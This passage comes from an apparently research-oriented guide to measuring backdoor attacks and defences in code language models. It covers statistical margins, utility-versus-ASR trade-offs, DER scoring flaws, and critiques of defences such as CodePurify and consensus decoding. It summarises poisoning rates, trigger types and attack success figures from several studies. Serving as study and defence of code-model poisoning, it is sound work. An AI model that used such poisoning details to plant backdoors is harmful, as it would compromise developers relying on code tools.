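2. The tester runs both models on the same items and calculates the difference in accuracy, backdoored minus benign.
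3. The tester calculates a one-sided 95% lower bound for that difference.
4. If the bound is above −3 points, the test supports the claim that the backdoored model is not worse by 3 points or more.

The tester has to set the margin before the test because almost any result can be made to look acceptable by changing the margin afterwards. A suitable margin depends on what the model is for. Losing 3 points may hardly matter in a tool that suggests comments, but could matter a great deal in a vulnerability detector that checks thousands of functions.

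The number of items needed depends on the share of discordant pairs, which are items that exactly one of the two models gets right. If d is that share, m is the margin and the two models are equally accurate, the approximate number is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d ÷ m²

The 1.645 sets a one-sided 5% level, so a model whose true loss equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing. The 0.842 sets 80% power, so a model that is truly as good as the benign one has an 80% chance of passing. With d = 0.20 and m = 0.03, the test needs about 1,370 items.

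The same formula gives the smallest margin that a test set of a given size can support.

| Test items | Smallest margin, with 20% discordant pairs |
|---|---|
| 27 (ARIA's detection test, inferred) | 21 points |
| 164 (HumanEval) | 8.7 points |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 5.0 points |
| 1,370 | 3.0 points |
| 2,732 (Devign's test set) | 2.1 points |

The first figure is rough because the formula uses a normal approximation. If only 10% of the pairs are discordant, each margin needs half as many items. If the backdoored model is truly 1 point worse, showing that the loss is less than 3 points takes about 3,090 items instead of 1,370.

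ARIA's rule for accepting an instruction compares clean scores on only 20 items and makes no allowance for chance, so it is not a non-inferiority test.

When a backdoor is inserted during training, a large test set can show that a particular poisoned model is nearly as good as a particular benign model. A claim about the attack in general also requires several training runs for both kinds of model.

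### Clean scores in the TNCS study

The TNCS study comes closer to this than most because it repeats the training. The table gives the averages and standard deviations of its clean scores for CodeBERT. F1 is a percentage here, and CodeBLEU is a version of BLEU that also compares the structure of the code.

| Task and measure | Clean model | Poisoned, random selection | Poisoned, TNCS |
|---|---|---|---|
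| Defect detection, accuracy | 63.10 ± 0.42 | 62.88 ± 0.70 | 62.68 ± 0.55 |
| Clone detection, F1 | 90.71 ± 0.81 | 90.82 ± 0.90 | 91.01 ± 0.65 |
| Code repair, CodeBLEU | 74.64 ± 0.82 | 75.35 ± 0.60 | 75.17 ± 0.87 |

On code repair, the two sets of poisoned models scored 0.71 and 0.53 points higher than the clean model. These gains are no larger than the clean model's standard deviation, so they are poor evidence that poisoning improves code repair.

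The poisoned scores are averages over dozens of runs, covering five trigger types and three poisoning rates. The study doesn't report the number of clean runs. If there were three, and the standard deviations are for individual runs, the gain of 0.71 is about 1.5 standard errors. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the clean model, so training more poisoned models would hardly reduce it.

Both gains also depend on the same clean runs, so they are not two independent pieces of evidence.

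The researchers describe clean performance as "essentially unchanged" because every average is within one point of the clean model's. They report no test of this and don't say that they chose the one-point margin beforehand. The data support the claim fairly well for code repair, where the lower bounds for both differences are about −0.7 to −0.8 points under the same assumptions about the clean runs, which would be within the margin. For TNCS on defect detection, the lower bound is about −1.1 points, which would be just outside it. Averaging over all the triggers and poisoning rates could also hide a larger loss in one setting.

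### Significant differences that may not come from the poison

The opposite mistake is to treat a significant difference as an effect of the backdoor. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026) trained CodeBERT to summarise Python functions and compared the BLEU scores of the original model and poisoned versions on clean test data. The original model scored 17.69.

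| Poisoning rate | Fixed trigger | Trigger generated from a grammar | Trigger fitted to each function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.69 | 16.50 | 18.54 |
| 10% | 17.55 | 18.26 | 18.37 |

All six differences from the original have p-values below 0.001 on the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two models' scores item by item and accounts for the size of each difference. Even the model that scored 17.55, only 0.14 points below the original, differs significantly from it. Le and colleagues still call the effects negligible because they are all below 10%. This is reasonable as a judgement of size, because Roy and colleagues found that people's preferences don't reliably follow BLEU differences of less than two points.

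The p-values show that the scores of these particular models differ by more than the random choice of test functions would explain. They don't show that the poison caused the differences, because two benign models trained with different seeds could also differ significantly on a large test set, and Le and colleagues mention no repeated training runs.

Variation between runs is a likely explanation for these differences in BLEU. With the fixed trigger, poisoning 1% of the data raised BLEU by 1.00 point, while poisoning 10% lowered it by 0.14. With the grammar-based trigger, poisoning 1% lowered it by 1.19 points, while poisoning 10% raised it by 0.57. If the poison had a consistent effect on clean summaries, the direction of that effect would probably not change with the amount of poison, or change in opposite ways for the two triggers.

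Le and colleagues also report much larger gains on poisoned test data, with BLEU reaching 26.40, and warn that these could mislead developers into preferring a poisoned model. Almost all of the gain comes from the makeup of the test set. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a tenth of the test items have the attacker's sentence as the reference answer, and the poisoned models reproduce it every time. A model that scores 18.26 on the clean items and 100 on the poisoned ones would average about 26.4, even though its ordinary summaries are hardly better than the original model's. The warning still applies to developers who take test items from the same poisoned source as the training data. A very small p-value would not protect them, because the difference is real on that test set and would recur each time they ran the test.

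## Reporting the two measurements together

A plot can show the attack success rate (ASR) and the effect on clean-task utility together. Each point is one attack in one setting. The vertical axis is the ASR, and the horizontal axis is the change in clean score, which is the backdoored model's score minus that of its matched baseline. Points left of zero show a loss of utility. A line can join an attack's points in order of increasing poisoning rate.

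*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences for image classifiers, uses a similar plot with clean accuracy itself on one axis. That works when all the points come from one model and dataset, but when the baselines differ, the change from baseline is easier to read. Accuracy, BLEU and pass rates are still different units, so each task needs its own plot.

### When one attack dominates another

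One attack dominates another if it is at least as good on both measurements and better on at least one. If each attack is better on a different measurement, neither dominates, and the choice depends on how much utility the attacker is willing to lose.

In *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested three attacks on CodeT5. The task was to write Python programs that contain database queries, and the benign model had a BLEU score of 75.33.

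| Trigger | Change in BLEU, 1% poisoned | ASR, 1% poisoned | Change in BLEU, 5% poisoned | ASR, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One inserted word | −0.44 | 58.18% | −0.61 | 96.97% |
| Three inserted words | −4.46 | 85.45% | −4.73 | 98.79% |
| Sentence structure | −0.98 | 50.91% | +0.61 | 95.76% |

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the one-word attack dominates the sentence structure attack. The three-word attack has a much higher ASR than either but loses about four more BLEU points. At 5%, no attack dominates another, because the order by ASR is the reverse of the order by BLEU.

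The one case where an attack beats another on both measurements is also uncertain. The two attacks differ by about half a BLEU point and, if the test had 165 items as the rates suggest, by 12 successes. Yang and colleagues list only one random seed. Error bars for both measurements would show how easily the ranking could reverse.

Sometimes the differences in utility are too small to matter. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, six ways of choosing the poisoned examples had average clean accuracies between 62.50% and 63.26% on defect detection, with standard deviations of 0.42 to 0.70 points. It makes sense to treat the six methods as tied on utility and compare their ASRs.

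Plotting results at several poisoning rates can also reveal an outlier. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, CodeBERT's clean BLEU with the one-word trigger was 58.99 at 1%, 45.42 at 2% and 55.84 at 5%, compared with 60.64 for the benign model. Researchers who tested only 2% would have concluded that the attack lowers BLEU by about 15 points. Since the score was higher at 5%, something other than the poisoning rate probably went wrong in the 2% training run.

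### Pass rates over ten poisoning rates

*A Disguised Wolf Is More Harmful Than a Toothless Tiger* (Wu and Sang, 2024) is an early example for code generation. Wu and Sang fine-tuned five open code models at ten poisoning rates from 0% to 100%, then measured pass@1 on HumanEval's 164 problems with and without the trigger. The models trained at 0% serve as the benign baseline.

Each cell below gives the ASR, then the change in clean pass@1 from that baseline in percentage points.

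| Model | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 3B | 0.0% / +0.8 | 27.4% / +4.9 | 99.4% / +3.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 57.7% / +1.8 | 95.1% / −3.7 | 100% / −6.1 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 6.7% / −1.2 | 75.0% / 0.0 | 100% / −3.7 |

The ASRs come from separate experiments in the same study, and the planted code was not always the same, so the pairs are approximate. On a plot, all three lines climb steeply, with small and irregular horizontal movement. DeepSeek-Coder lost 6.1 points, or ten problems, at 20%, but was only 0.6 points below its baseline at 100%. If the poison were causing the loss, the loss would probably not shrink as the poison increased. StarCoder2 15B comes closer to a real trend, losing 5.5 points at 80% and 6.5 at 100%.

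The benign model also needs a utility score with the trigger present, because the trigger can lower the pass rate even without poisoning. At 0% poisoning, DeepSeek-Coder passed 57.3% of the original problems but only 4.3% when Wu and Sang added the trigger sentence. After training at a poisoning rate of 20%, it passed 58.5% of the problems with the trigger.

On triggered prompts, the backdoored model scores 54 points higher than the benign model, probably because the trigger sentence disrupts the benign model. The poisoned examples paired that sentence with complete programs, so they probably taught the backdoored model to keep writing code when it appeared. Someone comparing only the triggered results would mistakenly conclude that the backdoor improved the model.

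Wu and Sang also measure how many of the programs that pass the tests contain the planted code. Multiplying this share by the triggered pass rate gives the share of all tasks for which the model produces a program that both passes the tests and contains the planted code.

### Combined scores

A single score makes ranking easier. The harmonic mean of the ASR a and the clean score u is

H = 2au ÷ (a + u)

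The combined score is low if either number is low, so a perfect ASR can't make up for a useless model. But the score also depends on how hard the ordinary task is. One remedy is to replace u with the share of utility kept, which is the backdoored model's clean score divided by the benign model's. The table compares both versions on invented results.

| Attack | Benign score | Backdoored clean score | ASR | H with clean score | H with share kept |
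|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, no loss | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Easy task, no loss | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Easy task, weak backdoor | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Easy task, damaged model | 0.90 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The first two attacks are equally successful and do no damage, yet the first version of the score gives them 0.61 and 0.90. The second version fixes that but gives the last two attacks the same score, although one has a backdoor that often fails and the other reduces the model's utility by 40%.

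The second version also gives a higher score when the baseline is weak. In the detection test by Chen and colleagues, ARIA's clean accuracy was 1.24 times that of the benign instruction. Combining that ratio with ARIA's average ASR of 0.927 gives a score of 1.06, which is above the intended maximum.

For most studies, it is safer to report the ASR and the change in clean-task utility from a matched baseline separately. A combined score is reasonable when someone has to rank hundreds of results or an automated search has to pick one candidate, but the ranking should include both original measurements. Researchers who need a ranking can instead set the largest acceptable loss of utility and rank the attacks within that limit by ASR.

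### Scoring defences

A defence needs the same two measurements, with the aims reversed. It should leave as little attack success as possible and cost as little clean performance as possible. BackdoorBench combines the two in a defence effectiveness rating (DER):

DER = (max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1) ÷ 2

Both drops are fractions between 0 and 1. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses DER to compare defences with a single number and chooses the setting of its own defence that has the highest DER. A real defender couldn't choose a setting that way without knowing the trigger, because calculating DER requires the ASR.

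A defence that does nothing has a DER of 0.5. Suppose another defence destroys a ten-class image classifier, reducing its ASR from 100% to 0% and its accuracy from 91% to 10%. Its DER is 0.595, which is higher than the score for leaving the model alone. The problem is worse on tasks where the original model is only slightly better than guessing, because there is less accuracy to lose.

### CodePurify

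CodePurify is a defence that changes suspicious inputs before they reach the model. It hides each name and statement in turn and measures how much the model's confidence changes. If one has far more influence than the others, CodePurify treats it as a trigger and replaces it with ordinary code.

Mu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CodePurify*, tested the defence on three tasks. Each row below gives the average over four attacks at two poisoning rates. The clean score is accuracy for the two detection tasks and BLEU for program repair. Every figure is on a scale of 0 to 100.

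| Task and model | ASR, no defence | ASR, CodePurify | Clean score, no defence | Clean score, CodePurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, CodeBERT | 99.92 | 44.24 | 62.52 | 62.29 |
| Defect detection, CodeT5 | 99.10 | 4.32 | 60.54 | 59.56 |
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | 100 | 17.98 | 96.93 | 96.62 |
| Clone detection, CodeT5 | 100 | 16.86 | 97.31 | 95.82 |
| Program repair, CodeBERT | 99.53 | 2.39 | 83.29 | 83.14 |
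| Program repair, CodeT5 | 98.97 | 2.56 | 83.59 | 83.45 |

The repair results are the clearest, because a model would rarely write the attacker's code by accident. CodePurify nearly eliminated the attacks and lowered BLEU by only about 0.15 points. ONION, an earlier defence that deletes words it flags as unusual, left an ASR of 47.62% on CodeBERT and cut BLEU to 47.76, so CodePurify did better on both measurements there. However, a version of CodePurify that changes every input, instead of only the suspicious ones, reduced BLEU by 25% on CodeBERT and 32% on CodeT5.

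The defect detection results are harder to interpret because an ordinary missed defect counts as a successful attack. A detector with 62% accuracy could easily miss enough defects without a backdoor to produce the remaining 44.24% on CodeBERT, so that figure may not indicate a partial failure. The trigger-only control would show how much of it is due to the attack.

CodeT5's ASR of 4.32% may be suspiciously low. A detector with about 60% accuracy would normally miss so few defects only if it also flagged about 70% of safe functions. CodeT5 may do that. If it doesn't, CodePurify's replacements may make code look defective, which would lower the ASR below the model's ordinary miss rate. Mu and colleagues could check by making similar replacements in safe functions and counting the false alarms.

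DER would not separate these possibilities, and a useless detector can even score higher on it than CodePurify, whose DER on CodeBERT is 0.78. A defence that made the model call every function defective would have an ASR of zero. Its accuracy would be 46%, because 1,255 of the 2,732 test functions are defective, and its DER would be 0.92.

### The Verilog decoding defence

*Semantic Consensus Decoding* protects models that write Verilog. A small second model extracts the functional requirements from the user's request, leaving out remarks about style or quality, where the researchers expect most triggers to be. The code model then predicts each token twice, once from the full request and once from the extracted requirements. The more the two predictions differ, the more the defence relies on the one from the extracted requirements.

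Across three code models and three attacks, the average ASR fell from about 89% to 2.16% on VerilogEval (156 tasks) and 1.39% on ResBench (56 tasks). The ResBench figure may be slightly too low. A separate table of results at different strengths gives an average of about 2.6% at the default setting, and CodeLlama's result in the main comparison matches a stronger setting.

The researchers conclude that the defence preserves or improves code quality. They set out to test this on clean inputs, but they measured the pass rates with the defence on triggered ones. Those rates show that the models still write working code under attack, but not how the defence affects code quality on clean inputs, which make up nearly all of a user's requests.

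The largest reported gain is also doubtful. CodeLlama's pass@1 on VerilogEval was 44.16% with the defence, compared with 35.26% for the benign model. But its pass rates with the defence are consistent with a test set of 132 or 84 tasks, not 156. At the defence's weakest setting, the pass rate rose by 6.7 points even though the ASR barely changed. The gain may therefore come mostly from leaving out some tasks.

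The researchers also tried an extreme version that replaced the extracted requirements with only the module header, which names the circuit's inputs and outputs. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder on triggered VerilogEval tasks, with DER calculated from the pass rate instead of accuracy.

| Defence | ASR | pass@1 | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.09% | 45.94% | 0.50 |
| Semantic Consensus Decoding | 3.42% | 44.66% | 0.94 |
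| Header only | 0.00% | 17.10% | 0.82 |

The header-only version has a perfect ASR because it discards the text containing the trigger, but that text also describes what the model should build. The researchers reject this version because the pass rate falls so far. By ASR alone, it would be the best defence in the table, and its DER still looks reasonably good.

### What a defence costs a benign model

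The clean score can also mislead in the other direction, by making a defence look harmless to the model. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) presents TSBD, a defence for image classifiers. Average clean accuracy was 91.70% with TSBD and 91.34% without it, which the researchers take as a sign that the defence does the model little harm.

*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) traced some gains of this kind to how BackdoorBench trains its models. For three of the benchmark's 16 attacks, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, should fall during training but never does. The backdoored models therefore have unusually low accuracy before any defence is applied, and defences that include further training can raise it.

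To separate this effect from any accuracy lost by removing a backdoor, Xu and colleagues ran each defence on a twin model with the same training but almost no poison. For one of the three attacks, three defences based on fine-tuning raised the twin's accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. After Xu and colleagues corrected the learning rate schedule, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points. TSBD also raised the accuracy of unpoisoned models, and the gain was 38% of its gain on backdoored models.

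The same control would work for code models. Running CodePurify or the Verilog defence on a benign model with clean inputs would show how much the defence reduces clean-task utility for a user whose model was never attacked.

### A report table for all three tasks

The table below works for vulnerability detection, comment generation and code generation.

| Item | What to report | Mistaken conclusion it prevents |
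|---|---|---|
| Four test conditions | The rate of target outputs and the task score for both models, on clean and triggered inputs | The backdoor caused a change that the trigger causes by itself |
| Counts as well as rates | The number of items, successes, excluded outputs and, if any, poisoned training examples | A rate of 100% on 27 items is as reliable as 100% on 2,700 |
| Success test | The rule for counting an output, the number of outputs per item, and the errors found in a sample checked by hand | An ordinary mistake or a broken program is a successful attack |
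| False trigger rate | The rate on ordinary inputs and on near misses, for both models | The backdoor stays hidden until the exact trigger appears |
| Baseline and its optimisation effort | The data, training and search that each model or instruction received | The backdoor improved the model, when extra training or a better prompt did |
| Overlap of validation and test items | The number of shared items, and which items decided when to stop the search | A candidate chosen for a lucky score is better at the task |
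| Seeds | The number of training runs or searches for each version, with the result of each | One good run is typical of the attack |
| Intervals | An interval for each rate and for the difference between the two models | A gap of a few test items is a real difference |
| Margin for "preserved" | The largest acceptable loss, chosen before the test, and the lower bound of the measured change | "No significant difference" means no loss |

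Only the task score and the success test need to change with the task. A report on vulnerability detection also needs recall and the false alarm rate. A report on comment generation needs a quality score measured on functions without the trigger, and one on code generation needs the number of generated programs that both work and contain the planted code.

Researchers testing a defence can fill in the table twice, once without the defence and once with it. The benign model's results on clean inputs then show how much the defence reduces clean-task utility when there is no backdoor to remove. If the researchers didn't measure something, they should write "not measured" in that row, so that readers don't mistake a missing false trigger rate for a rate of zero.
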